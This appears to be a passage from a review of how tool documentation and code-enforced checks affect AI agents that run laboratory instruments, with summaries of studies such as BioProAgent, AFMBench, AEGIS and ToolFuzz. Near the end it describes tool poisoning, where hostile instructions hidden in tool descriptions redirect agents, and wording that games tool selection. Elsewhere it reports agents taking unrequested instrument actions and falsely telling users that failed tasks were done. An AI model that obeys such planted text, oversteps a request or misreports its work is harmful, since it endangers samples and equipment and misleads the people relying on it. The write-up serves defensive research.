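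The server also checks whether the connected instrument can do what the agent asks. Each instrument's software lists which of 24 groups of functions it supports, such as tilting the stage or recording a diffraction pattern. If an agent calls a function from a group the instrument doesn't support, the server returns "UNSUPPORTED" with a reason, which is more useful than an obscure fault in the middle of an experiment.

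The order of calls, however, is mostly documented rather than enforced. NUANCE-MCP gives the model six written procedures as prompts. One is for electron energy-loss spectroscopy, which identifies elements from the energy that electrons lose in a sample. The steps, in order, are to check the instrument's capabilities and current state, record a reference, record the spectrum, identify the elements, and write a report.

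In tests, this appeared to be the weaker part of the design. All 120 tests of the software itself passed. In another 15 tests, a language model had to choose the tools and call them in sequence. Qwen2.5 7B passed 12 to 15 of these, depending on the run, and its failures came from changing the order of the steps. A range check cannot catch this mistake, because each call is valid by itself. Larger models may follow the procedures more reliably, but the tests didn't cover them. All the tests ran on a simulator. Dos Reis and Dravid report their validation on real instruments in a separate intellectual-property disclosure.

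### BioProAgent and its state machine

A state machine reduced success at the bank, but a different kind seems to have helped with biology protocols. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BioProAgent*, built an agent that writes a complete protocol as machine code before any instrument moves. Its state machine controls the stages of writing:

1. A language model drafts the protocol in words.
2. A second prompt reviews the science, for example whether the experiment has proper controls. If the draft fails, the model has to revise it.
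3. The model converts the approved draft into code.
4. A rule engine, which is ordinary software, compares each operation with the limits of 22 instruments. It also applies rules about state, such as a ban on shaking an unsealed plate.
5. If the engine finds a serious violation, the state machine sends the model back to repair the code. The task ends only when the code passes.

The rule engine works much like a gate because it examines the finished code, and it doesn't need to infer what the agent is doing. The team removed one part at a time to measure what each contributes. The compliance score starts at 1 and drops by 0.2 for each serious violation and 0.05 for each warning. The code score for long protocols also covers step order, parameters and format.

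| Version | Compliance of new code | Code score on long protocols | Compliance of faulty code after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.956 | 0.668 | 0.925 |
| Without the state machine | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.782 |
| Without verification | 0.902 | 0.648 | 0.782 |

The faulty code already scored 0.782 before any repair, so the two reduced versions seem to have repaired nothing. For new code, verification added only 0.054, because most of the code complied without it. The score fell to 0.049 without the state machine, probably because the agent often produced no usable code, not because it wrote dangerous instructions. Liu and colleagues call this drop a structural failure.

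An agent can also easily get a high compliance score by attempting little. Gemini 3 Flash, the model BioProAgent uses, scored 0.996 when the team asked it for code and applied no checks, but its parameter accuracy was 0.287, compared with 0.610 for the complete system.

Three general agent designs, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, had the same tools as BioProAgent, including the validator, and a written procedure that told them not to give a final answer until validation passed. On 30 programs with deliberate faults, BioProAgent repaired 90% and the other three repaired none.

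Enforcing the instruction did not solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues prevented ReAct from stopping before the validator approved its code, it still repaired nothing and looped endlessly every time. They attribute this to the long blocks of faulty code that filled the model's context. BioProAgent avoids this by replacing large blocks of data with short labels.

Strong reasoning models reduce the advantage of the state machine. DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode repaired 93.3% of the faulty programs both when prompted directly and inside BioProAgent. It succeeded on all nine long protocols when prompted directly but on only five inside BioProAgent, where its long reasoning filled the available context. However, its parameter accuracy when prompted directly was 0.414, compared with 0.718 for BioProAgent with Gemini 3 Flash. All these results come from simulation.

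### Busy instruments and parallel calls

Staff at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, have connected agents to real instruments, and they strongly favor enforcement. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) write in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* that prompts and written procedures can describe limits but are not safety boundaries, because a model may misinterpret or misapply them. They recommend putting limits into the instrument's firmware or control system where possible, and otherwise into the tool's code. Their advice is based on experience, not a controlled comparison.

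One suggested safeguard is a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, it lets the agent read values but not change them, and staff enable writing only on the channels that a particular job needs. The restriction still holds if the agent writes its own script and bypasses its tools.

Instruments also need protection from commands that are harmless alone but conflict when they overlap. Du and colleagues advise developers to mark an instrument as busy while it works and reject further commands. The facility's accelerator software already takes a similar approach, using variables that show when one process is changing the hardware and stop another from starting.

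A busy check in the harness is not enough because it covers only one agent. A scientist could move the same stage from a notebook without the harness detecting it. Du and colleagues therefore recommend a lock as close to the instrument as possible, which all agents, scripts and control screens must use. The lock records who holds it and expires if the holder's program crashes, and an operator can take it back at any time.

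Parallel calls can cause problems even without a collision. *EAA*, from the same facility, explains that many control libraries keep internal state and are designed to handle one command at a time, so overlapping requests can make them unreliable. Running the library in a separate process protects its internal state, but two commands to move the same stage could still overlap.

The pipetting robot's software has to check whether the arm is busy before it checks for a tip. Suppose the model requests `pick_up_tip` and `aspirate` together. If the software checks for a tip while the arm is still fetching one, it returns "No tip attached. Call pick_up_tip." An agent that follows this message would pick up a second tip on top of the first. If the software checks whether the arm is busy first, it returns "Busy: pick_up_tip is still running", which correctly leads the agent to wait.

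A lost connection creates a similar risk. If the network fails just after an `aspirate` request, the agent gets no reply, but the robot may already have drawn the liquid. Du and colleagues advise checking with the software that executed the command before resending it.

For irreversible steps, they want a person to approve the call. Code can enforce this too. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, an extra tool recorded the customer's consent, so a rule could require consent before a purchase just as it required a login. A laboratory could require a scientist's approval before the agent uses the last of a sample.

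### When a refusal works as documentation

A gate can explain a rule at the moment when the agent needs it. Here is one for `aspirate`, where `refuse` returns a message to the model and ends the call:

```python
def aspirate(volume_ul, source_well):
    if robot.current_call:
        refuse(f"Busy: {robot.current_call} is still running. "
               "Wait for it to finish, then repeat this call.")
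    if not robot.tip_attached:
        refuse("No tip attached. The arm has not moved. "
               "Call pick_up_tip, then repeat this call.")
    if not robot.plate_open:
        refuse("The lid is on, or no plate is loaded. The arm has "
               "not moved. Check the deck before you continue.")
    return robot.draw(volume_ul, source_well)
```

Suppose all seven tools have gates like this but no useful documentation, and an agent begins by calling `aspirate`. The call fails because the robot has no tip. The agent tries `pick_up_tip`, which fails because the arm hasn't been homed. It calls `home` and tries again, but the call fails because the plate is missing. After `load_plate` and `pick_up_tip` succeed, it returns to `aspirate`, which fails because the lid is still on. The agent eventually completes the transfer in 11 calls instead of seven. If the first error message had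 listed all the missing steps in order, it would have needed only eight. Either way, the agent learns the whole procedure from error messages and loses only a little time.

This works only if the agent follows the message, which the models in Ye and colleagues' tests often failed to do. In one successful correction from BioProAgent, the model's code sealed a plate and then tried to add a reagent. The rule engine reported that the container was already sealed, and the model swapped the two steps. Such order errors were the hardest to repair. Average compliance after correction was 0.870, compared with 0.970 for values outside an instrument's range, though each group had only ten cases.

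A refusal can also lead the agent to make a call that is permitted but wrong. In another of BioProAgent's examples, the code set a centrifuge to 25,000 g (times the force of gravity), above the limit of 15,000 g. The model changed the speed to 15,000 g and the code passed. But some particles that settle at the higher speed may stay suspended at the lower one, so the experiment could fail without an error. Elsewhere, the code named a plate that did not exist, and the model substituted `plate_1`, which might hold a different sample. In such cases, the message should state what the machine accepts and also tell the agent to check with the scientist.

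The timing of the refusal decides how much the mistake costs.

| Mistake | When the software can object | What the laboratory loses |
|---|---|---|
| No tip attached | Before the arm moves | One call |
| Lid on, and the software tracks lids | Before the arm moves | One call |
| Lid on, and nothing tracks lids | After the collision, if at all | The tip and perhaps the plate |
| Plate reader not warmed up | After the agent has added the dye | The sample |

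As an example of the last row, suppose the laboratory has to read a plate within 10 minutes of adding a dye, and the reader's lamp takes 15 minutes to warm up. The agent adds the dye and then calls `read_plate`. The gate returns the message, "The lamp is cold. Call warm_up_lamp and wait 15 minutes." The message is accurate and identifies the missing prerequisite, but the sample spoils before the lamp is ready.

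To save the sample, the software would have to check the lamp before the agent adds the dye, which is the last point when waiting does no harm. The check would have to go in `dispense`, which runs the same code for dye as for water, so the programmer would have to track which well holds the dye and tell `dispense` which measurement comes next. Alternatively, someone could add a sentence to the workflow guide: "Warm up the plate reader's lamp before you add the dye."

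## Laboratory studies that vary or withhold documentation

A note about warming up a lamp helps only if agents act on it. Lu and colleagues tested written constraints in the DocsChisel study, but with simulated office tools. The atomic layer deposition benchmark varied how much chemistry the request spelled out, and the EOS agent's missing beaker was a single failure. Four further studies changed or withheld written guidance for laboratory work involving X-ray microscopes, an atomic force microscope, a pipetting robot and software for analysing instrument data.

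### X-ray microscopes with and without a document database

An X-ray microscope images a sample from many angles, and software combines the images into a three-dimensional picture of the sample's interior. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026), who work for Zeiss, tested agents that operate the company's microscopes. The agents had tools to move the stage, take images, calculate distances and write acquisition recipes, and MCP provided these tools to the model with their usual descriptions. The agents could also search a database of instrument procedures, sample notes, earlier workflows and operating advice. As in Boiko and colleagues' early system, software found the entries closest to the agent's query and added them to the prompt.

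Johnson and Abshire compared three states of this database: full, pruned and switched off. To decide what to prune, they recorded which entries each run retrieved and looked for those that appeared more often in failed runs. They then read these entries and removed the ones that were obsolete, contradictory or meant for a different set-up. Some of the removed entries referred to tools that no longer existed, and others explained how a supervising agent should delegate work, which is no use to an agent working alone.

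The final comparison used Claude Sonnet 4 on 53 standard tests and five new measurement tasks. Four configurations paired a full or pruned database with one or two agents, and the fifth was a single agent with no database. The single agent with the pruned database did best overall, but several configurations came close, and the agent with no database did about as well on the 53 standard tests.

Every agent still had the tool descriptions, so this does not show that the agents could work without documentation. As Johnson and Abshire point out, these descriptions often explain when to use a tool, so a database entry with the same advice is redundant. The equivalent on the pipetting robot would be to remove the user guide but keep the full docstring of `aspirate`.

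The tests also left little room for an effect. Nearly every working configuration passed many of the single-action tests, and most configurations failed several of the long workflows. Extra text can't raise a score that is already near perfect, and it may do little for a task that is hard for other reasons. In the final comparison, the agents retrieved very few entries at a time, so even the full database added little text to each prompt.

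A run passed only if it met every check for its test. These checks could include the right measurement, the expected tool calls and time limits. Single agents often failed because they completed a task without calling the exact tool the test required. A document that describes the expected procedure could therefore raise the pass rate without improving the measurement.

The whole study was much larger than the final comparison, with 105 configurations, 1,949 runs and 49,109 retrievals. It used five models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. The study did not run every configuration on every test, which would have taken at least 5,565 runs. The number of repeats varied, and the prompts, software and microscopes changed during the study, so a difference between two groups of runs could have several causes.

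Most database entries showed no strong association with success or failure, including some workflow documents directly about tasks in the benchmark. Agents passed at similar rates without them, and retrieving them made the runs longer. The associations are hard to interpret because each agent's queries determined what it retrieved. An agent that is already having problems may look up advice on handling errors, and that advice will then seem to cause failures. Removing entries linked to failure did not consistently improve the results.

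Johnson and Abshire also trained a statistical model to predict whether a run would pass. They measured how often it ranked a passing run above a failing one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.78 for new configurations on familiar tests, but only 0.55 on tests it had not seen. Its most important predictor was the identity of the test, so it had largely learned which tests were hard. A laboratory that gets its best results from a pruned database on one set of tasks can't assume that the same database will suit a new kind of measurement.

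In the five new tasks, the agent was least reliable at counting defects inside a printed plastic block, for which it wrote new Python code during each run. It was more reliable at moving the stage and calculating the magnification, because fixed tools did the arithmetic. Adding documentation may be the wrong way to fix errors like those in the defect counts. Johnson and Abshire recommend turning repeated calculations into tested tools instead of having the model recreate them.

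### AFMBench on an atomic force microscope

An atomic force microscope records the height of a surface by moving a very fine tip across it on a flexible arm called a cantilever. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected agents to a real instrument and tested them on AFMBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks. Four models, all now well out of date, attempted each task three times: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B.

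The microscope's documentation consists of short pieces of Python code, each for one kind of operation. The agent searches for a suitable piece, adapts it and runs it. Of the 100 tasks, 66 involve this lookup, and 50 of those, such as setting the image width or withdrawing the tip, need only the documentation. Other tasks require a calculation or image analysis, sometimes along with the lookup.

| What the task requires | GPT-4o's success rate |
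|---|---|
| Documentation | 88.3% |
| Calculation | 56.7% |
| Image analysis | 33.3% |
| Documentation and calculation | 36.7% |
| Documentation and image analysis | 23.3% |

On tasks where the documentation was sufficient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.3%, nearly as high as GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 63.7%. These scores measure how well the models used the documentation but not how much it helped, because no agent attempted the tasks without it.

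Mandal and colleagues withheld part of the documentation for safety. They left out the code for factory calibration, laser alignment and other operations in which a small mistake could damage the instrument. They also told the agent to adapt the code it found rather than write its own. This is weaker protection than a check that blocks forbidden commands, because the tool that runs the agent's scripts appears to accept any Python code. A model that had learned the manufacturer's library in training might still write a forbidden command. The team checked that the agent would not install outside software, but they did not compare it with an agent that had the full documentation.

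### Wrong agents, faulty code and unrequested steps

The AFMBench system has one agent for the microscope and another for image data, and a planner passes each request to one of them. When an attempt failed, the researchers checked whether the planner had chosen the right agent, then whether that agent had chosen the right tool, and then whether its code was correct. They classified unrequested steps as errors in following instructions.

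GPT-4o failed in 29% of its 300 attempts. It wrote faulty code in 21.7% of attempts, took unrequested steps or otherwise departed from the instructions in 5.7%, used the wrong agent in 1.3% and used the wrong tool in 0.3%. An earlier version of the paper, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025), includes the agents' prompts, the tool descriptions and examples of each error.

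In the example of faulty code, a user asked for a change to one of the microscope's control settings, and the script failed because it had not created an object called `application`. Every piece of code in the documentation includes the line that creates this object, so the script seems to have omitted a documented first step. The agent read the error message and searched the documentation again.

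Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common mistake was choosing the wrong agent, which it did in 28.3% of its attempts. In one example, it sent a request to analyse an image file to the microscope agent. That agent searched the documentation for code to read the file, although the search tool's description excludes code for displaying images. A fuller prompt might have helped, because the planner's published prompt has a slot for the agents' names but doesn't otherwise describe their duties. But GPT-4o rarely made this mistake with the same prompt, and Mandal and colleagues attribute the problem to Claude's reasoning. Switching to MCP did not help Claude, which scored 37% on ten of the tasks with MCP and 43% with the original framework.

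Unrequested steps are more worrying on a real instrument. In one case, a user asked the agent only to change the cantilever in the microscope's software. The agent did so, then moved the tip towards the surface and scanned an image. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and suggest that models may be acting from memory instead of following their instructions.

The microscope agent's prompt may also have caused the two unrequested actions. It lists three steps for capturing an image: set the parameters, approach the surface if directed to do so, and scan. The unrequested actions match the last two steps, so the agent may have followed the whole documented sequence when the request needed only the first step. If so, a workflow guide can cause extra calls as well as prevent missing ones, and it should state when the whole sequence applies. The team did not repeat the request without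 the three steps, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Five wordings of one request

The AFMBench team also tested how the wording of a request affects GPT-4o. Each request asked GPT-4o to scan a graphite surface at several force settings, calculate the average friction at each and plot the results. In this system, an agent writes "NEED HELP" to hand the work to another agent and "FINAL ANSWER" to finish. Some versions of the request reminded the agent of these keywords.

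| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Detailed, with the keywords in capitals | Completed |
| Numbered steps, with the keywords in capitals | Completed |
| Short | Wrong experiment |
| Detailed, without the keywords | Partly completed |
| Detailed, with the keywords in lower case | Partly completed |

The harness may be responsible for the apparent extreme sensitivity to wording in the last row. It decides what happens next by searching the agent's reply for the keywords. If the request led the model to write "need help" in lower case, a search for the phrase in capitals would miss it and the second agent would never start. A tool for handing over work would avoid this problem because the model would not have to reproduce an exact phrase.

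The table is also limited evidence about documentation because it concerns the user's request, and Mandal and colleagues list only one result for each version. The requests differed in force settings as well as wording. Still, the model got the experiment wrong when given the short request, which left more for it to work out.

### AEGIS and 22 written rules

A script for a liquid handler can run without errors and still ruin an experiment. For example, scientists running a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA, include a control well with no added DNA to reveal contamination. If the robot uses the same tip for a DNA sample and then for the control, it reports no error, but the control is useless because the tip can carry DNA into it.

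*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for such mistakes in OT-2 scripts. The checker uses 22 written rules for common types of experiment, including one that requires a fresh tip between DNA samples and the control. A language model reads the rules and a script, lists any violations, and passes or fails the script.

The test used 24 scripts. The researchers took 11 that were supposed to be correct, mostly from Opentrons, and made 13 faulty ones that each broke one rule. Two of the 11 turned out to use tips incorrectly, which left nine correct scripts and 15 faulty ones. Five models checked every script with and without the rules. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including a programming reference that explained functions such as `transfer` and the setting that controls when the robot changes tips.

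Every model caught all 13 deliberate errors in both conditions. The difference was in how often they rejected correct scripts.

| Model | False alarms with rules | False alarms without rules | F1 with rules | F1 without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 0.968 | 0.800 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 0.968 | 0.789 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0.968 | 0.909 |
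| GPT-4o | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 0.938 | 0.789 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 0.909 | 0.789 |

The five models raised 8 false alarms in total with the rules and 33 without them. The F1 scores make the models without rules look better than they were. A checker that rejected all 24 scripts would also catch every error and would score 0.769. Without the rules, three of the models scored barely higher than that, because each rejected eight of the nine correct scripts.

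The models evidently knew enough biology to recognise the deliberate errors. The rules seem to have helped by limiting what counted as a problem, so the models stopped objecting to unusual but valid choices. Rules in ordinary code were not enough by themselves, since a program that searched the scripts for known patterns missed five errors and scored 0.741. Finding some of these errors required following the script's logic, such as when a loop repeatedly called `transfer` and relied on its default setting for tips.

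The test favours the written rules because every deliberate error broke one of them. It does not show whether the checker would detect an undocumented error. It also included only nine correct scripts on which the checker could raise a false alarm.

AEGIS measures how much rules help a model check a finished script, which the model can compare with the rules one by one. An agent running a robot instead has to remember the right rule at the right moment, and in the MANTRA tests agents often broke rules that were in their manual. Setty and colleagues did not test whether a model given the 22 rules writes better scripts. It might make fewer mistakes, or it might change tips so often that it wastes them.

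A script that follows every rule can still fail physically, so AEGIS has a second part that monitors the pipette with a camera. In five trials with a missing tip, it detected the problem every time.

### MatToolBench without its workflow hints

*MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents use materials-science software. Its 204 tasks cover ten programs, libraries and databases. In some tasks the agent writes code, and in others it works from screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. The agent's prompt normally includes hints about each program. The researchers removed these hints for some of the software and repeated the tasks with the same 50-step limit.

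The table gives the main results. Except for OriginPro, the numbers of successes are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Software | Model | Text removed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADE, for X-ray diffraction data | Doubao-seed-1-8 | Instruction to close a dialog first | 5 → 1 of 20 |
| DigitalMicrograph, for microscope images | Doubao-seed-1-8 | Instruction to close a panel first | 4 → 0 of 20 |
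| Materials Project, a database | GPT-5.4 | Sample code | 3 → 0 of 20 |
| OPTIMADE, a standard for database queries | GPT-5.4 | Sample code | 17 → 15 of 20 |
| OPTIMADE | Doubao-seed-1-8 | Sample code | 14 → 14 of 20 |
| OriginPro, for scientific plots | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Template script and workflow | 9 → 3 of 16 |

The JADE hint is the closest of these to a precondition. Each task begins with a file-opening dialog already on the screen, but it accepts only reference patterns, not sample data. An agent that tries to load its data there gets stuck and cannot recover. The hint tells the agent to close the dialog first, much as a docstring might tell it to take the lid off a plate. The agent could see the dialog in its screenshots but could not tell from them what it would accept. Even with the hint, Doubao failed 15 of the 20 tasks, so the dialog was only one of its problems.

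The DigitalMicrograph result is less useful because a floating panel can cover the name of the open file, which the scoring software needs to read. Without the hint, an agent could open the right file, leave the panel in place and lose credit. Some of the fall from four successes to none may therefore reflect the scoring rather than the agent's work.

For database queries, the value of sample code depended on the database. Wu and colleagues suggest that models can already use OPTIMADE's standard query language because of their training, whereas the Materials Project's interface is more specialised and keeps changing. A laboratory's own robot is probably more like the Materials Project, since few models will have been trained on its functions.

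In OriginPro, Claude produced the required plot file in 9 of 16 tasks when it had a template script and workflow instructions. Without the template, it produced the file in 8, but the quality score for its plots fell from 8 to 5 out of 16. When the team also removed the workflow instructions, Claude produced the file in only 3 tasks, and the quality score fell to 2.2. The template therefore mainly improved the plots, while the workflow instructions seem to have helped Claude produce a file at all.

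The third condition removed the instructions but also gave the agent a harder starting position. The software had opened OriginPro's script editor before the agent started in the first two conditions, whereas in the third the agent had to find and open the editor itself. We therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 8 successes to 3 came from each change.

The numbers are also small. If the two sets of tasks were independent samples, a difference as large as OriginPro's 9 against 3 would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and one as large as JADE's 5 against 1 about 18% of the time. Wu and colleagues also ran the models at a setting that makes their output vary, so a second run could produce somewhat different counts. The consistent direction of the results is more persuasive than any single row.

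### The missing experiment

None of these four studies keeps everything else the same while adding or removing a precondition in the definition of a tool that moves an instrument. Ríos-García and colleagues came close because their tests included atomic force microscopy, but they varied the overall level of detail. The missing experiment would give agents the same tools and tasks in four conditions.

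| | Gates off | Gates on |
|---|---|---|
| **Precondition lines absent** | How often models guess the rules | What refusals achieve without documentation |
| **Precondition lines present** | What documentation achieves without refusals | Whether documentation still helps when code enforces the rules |

On the pipetting robot, one such line would be "The plate must be open. If the lid is on, call remove_lid." The other version could replace it with a harmless sentence of the same length, such as "The tip enters the well from above and draws liquid through its lower end." The rest of the prompt, including names and parameters, would stay the same, as would the model version and the harness, which changed during the X-ray microscopy study.

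The choice of rules matters because models can guess some of them, probably including the lid rule. The rule that the plate must arrive before the robot picks up a tip is harder to guess because it is this laboratory's own policy. A third could be the rule about the plate reader's lamp, where a refusal comes too late. If the added lines helped only with the last two rules, laboratories could focus on documenting their own policies and timing.

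A refusal message such as "The lid is on. Call remove_lid" would give the agent the information removed from the documentation, so in the main experiment the gate should return only "Call refused." A fifth condition could add the explanation to test how much it helps. The missing tip is also a problem, because the real robot detects it and returns an error even with the added gates off. A simulator could omit that error.

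Some tasks should start with the plate already open, and some should require two transfers from the same plate. These would test whether an agent follows a written sequence when it doesn't need to, as may have happened with the cantilever. Other tasks should switch to a second plate halfway through, so that the agent has to remove another lid.

The researchers should separately count calls that break a rule on the first attempt, refusals, unnecessary calls, spoiled samples and completed transfers, because a single pass-or-fail score would hide much of what the experiment could find. In Ye and colleagues' tests, for example, many completed tasks included a mistake that was later corrected.

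The experiment would also need many more runs than most of the comparisons above. If the precondition lines cut the share of runs with a violation from 20% to 10%, the researchers would need about 200 independent runs in each condition, or 800 per model, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using many different requests would be more informative than repeating a few. At five minutes each, 800 runs would take a robot 67 hours, so most of them should use a simulator that tracks the tip, the plate and the lid. A smaller set on the real robot, with water and soft lids that don't damage the tips, could show whether the simulator's results hold.

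## Descriptions that are wrong, out of date or written to mislead

An agent that isn't told about a precondition may guess it correctly or check before acting, but a false description removes the reason to check. Suppose `aspirate` has always homed the arm before moving to a well, and its docstring includes the sentence "Homes the arm first." The manufacturer then releases a firmware update that drops this step to save a few seconds per call, but nobody edits the docstring.

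A week later, an operator straightens a plate, nudges the arm a few millimetres out of position and mentions this to the agent. The agent relies on the docstring's statement that `aspirate` homes the arm, so it calls `aspirate` directly, and the tip comes down beside the well. Without that statement, it might well have called `home()` first, which takes only a few seconds.

An update that adds homing can also contaminate samples. If an agent draws liquid from two wells into the same tip, the half-full tip would now cross the deck between the two calls and could drip into other samples.

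Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this effect in *Experience Rot*, though they studied agents' outdated experience rather than outdated docstrings. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest. Six models each did a task on one version, then a similar task on either the same version or, without warning, the other. In one set of tests, the documentation gave only the range of each number, while the request for the first task explained what the number meant, so agents switched to the other version were relying on something close to an outdated written rule.

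Agents with valid experience always succeeded. Agents with no earlier task succeeded 63% of the time, because the meaning they assumed was sometimes right. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. They all used the old meaning in their first attempt, so the few that succeeded had noticed the error and corrected it. In 92% of the failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

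The survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) describes a similar result for models that read programs. Incorrect documentation clearly reduced their understanding of the code, while missing documentation made little difference. Unlike those models, a laboratory agent usually can't read the code itself, so missing documentation is probably a bigger problem for it.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

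In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Their program collected each tool's code, including the helper functions it calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared this with the tool's name, schema and description. Because the model's answer depended on how the question was framed, the team asked it once whether the two agreed and once whether they disagreed, and settled any conflict with a third prompt.

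The program found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, 9.9% of the total, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The true number of mismatches is probably higher. When the team checked 400 results by hand, 4% of the reported mismatches were false alarms, and 2.5% of the tools that passed had a mismatch. Far more tools passed than failed, so these error rates imply about 2,200 mismatches, or 13% of the tools with a description.

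The most common type of mismatch, at 35%, was a tool described as doing more than its code does. For example, one tool for placing orders on an exchange is described as requiring the user's approval at a confirmation prompt, but its code submits the order immediately. An agent might not ask the user for approval because it relies on the tool to do so, just as the pipetting agent relied on `aspirate` to home the arm. Undeclared side effects made up about a quarter of the mismatches. One tool described as converting PDF files locally uploads them to an outside service, which could expose a laboratory's unpublished results.

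Also in 2026, Li, Ma and colleagues, in *Don't believe everything you read*, found substantial mismatches in about 13% of 10,240 servers. The similar percentage is partly a coincidence, because they counted servers instead of tools and looked only for functions in the code that the description omits. They also used descriptions from each project's repository, such as its README file, which the model may never receive. Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy. None of the 19 servers with more than 10,000 GitHub stars had the worst mismatches, but only four matched their descriptions fully, compared with 53% of the least popular servers.

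Benchmarks can also contain tool descriptions that do not match the code. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a bug report about τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. According to the report, one tool's description refers to direct flights, but its code finds flights with one stop.

Shi and colleagues list outdated documentation as one cause of mismatches, but they did not count how many it causes. Neither study's method would detect the homing problem, because the firmware update does not change the Python code of `aspirate`.

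### ToolFuzz

A laboratory can also look for faulty documentation by giving an agent requests and watching what goes wrong. Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025), in *ToolFuzz*, automated this for 32 tools from LangChain, a library for building agents, and 35 tools that they wrote themselves. Their program, also called ToolFuzz, looks for crashes in three steps:

1. It generates inputs in the format that the tool's code expects, runs the tool and keeps the inputs that cause an error.
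2. A language model checks whether the documentation permits each of these inputs. If it does, the model writes a natural request that should lead to the input.
3. The agent receives the request, and ToolFuzz records whether the tool fails again.

In one example, a map tool rejects searches of 100 characters or more, a limit that its description leaves out.

To find wrong answers, ToolFuzz writes several requests with the same meaning and compares the agent's calls, the tool's outputs and the final answers. For example, a search for a "grocery store near San Jose" found nothing, while one for a "supermarket near San Jose, USA" found ten shops. A language model also answers the requests without the tool, and ToolFuzz treats its most common answer as the expected one. ToolFuzz reports a problem only if the calls and outputs both differ and the agent's answer doesn't match the expected answer.

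ToolFuzz reported wrong answers for 1,156 of 2,521 requests. The team checked these reports by hand and found 622 real failures and 534 false alarms (46%). Two simpler methods, which had GPT-4o write difficult requests directly, found only 11 and 15 real failures, and more than 90% of their reports were false alarms. For crashes, the three methods found about the same number of distinct errors (38 to 42), but ToolFuzz needed 3,297 requests, while the others each needed more than 20,000.

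In one real case, a user asked an agent to search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for cancer papers from 2020. The agent added "2020" to its search terms and got a paper from 2024. The search tool's description did not mention PubMed's special format for dates. Once the description included the format, the agent found a paper from 2020.

Milev and colleagues then had a language model use the failed requests to repair the documentation. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate on file-management tasks rose from 21.5% to 30.4% with one tool and from 22.2% to 33.4% with a set of tools. On GitHub tasks it rose from 62.6% to 68.8%. Rewriting the documentation without the failed requests produced much of this gain, so using them added only about 1.5 to 5 points over the best alternative.

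On the pipetting robot, ToolFuzz could send the requests "50 µL from A1" and "0.05 mL from A1". If the docstring omits the unit, the agent might pass 50 in one call and 0.05 in the other, which would reveal the omission. ToolFuzz would probably miss the false sentence about homing, because both requests would lead to the same call and the same returned volume. It also tests one tool at a time, so it isn't designed to find missing rules about the order of calls. Because it needs thousands of requests, in practice it has to run on a simulator, which may still behave like the old firmware.

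### Wording that attracts calls

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*), tested how much a tool's description can change an agent's choice when the tool's function stays the same. For each of 258 requests that needed one tool, they gave the model two copies of that tool, one with an edited description. They ran each request twice, swapping the order of the copies, because models strongly prefer the first tool listed. When the descriptions were identical, Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second copy.

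The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited copy, divided by how often it correctly used the original. A value of 1 means no preference.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective and urges its use whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Developed by Google." | 1.4 | 1.0 |
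| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Longer text | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| A usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Several changes together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The team repeated the comparison with ten models, including some small ones trained for tool use. The claim that a tool was the most effective worked on all of them. It had the largest effect on o4-mini, a reasoning model, which correctly used the edited copy in 87% of cases and the original in none. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

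The choice did no harm in this test because the two copies were identical, but a boastful description could also lead an agent to call a pipetting tool that handles thick liquids badly. A description can skew an agent's choice even if its author does not intend to mislead anyone, because an example or a longer text can also make the agent more likely to call a tool. A team that documents its tool well may therefore draw the agent away from a better tool that has only a one-line description.

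### Hostile instructions

A description from a third party can also contain instructions that serve its author instead of the user. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Once the description is in the prompt, it can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. In a laboratory, a poisoned description could affect how the agent uses a robot or handles unpublished data.

In tests reported in *MCPXKIT* (2025), descriptions written to change how an agent used other, harmless tools succeeded more than 70% of the time, as did descriptions written to promote their own tool as the best. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers. The 20 agent set-ups tested generally failed to resist these attacks, and more capable models were often easier to exploit, perhaps because they follow instructions more closely.

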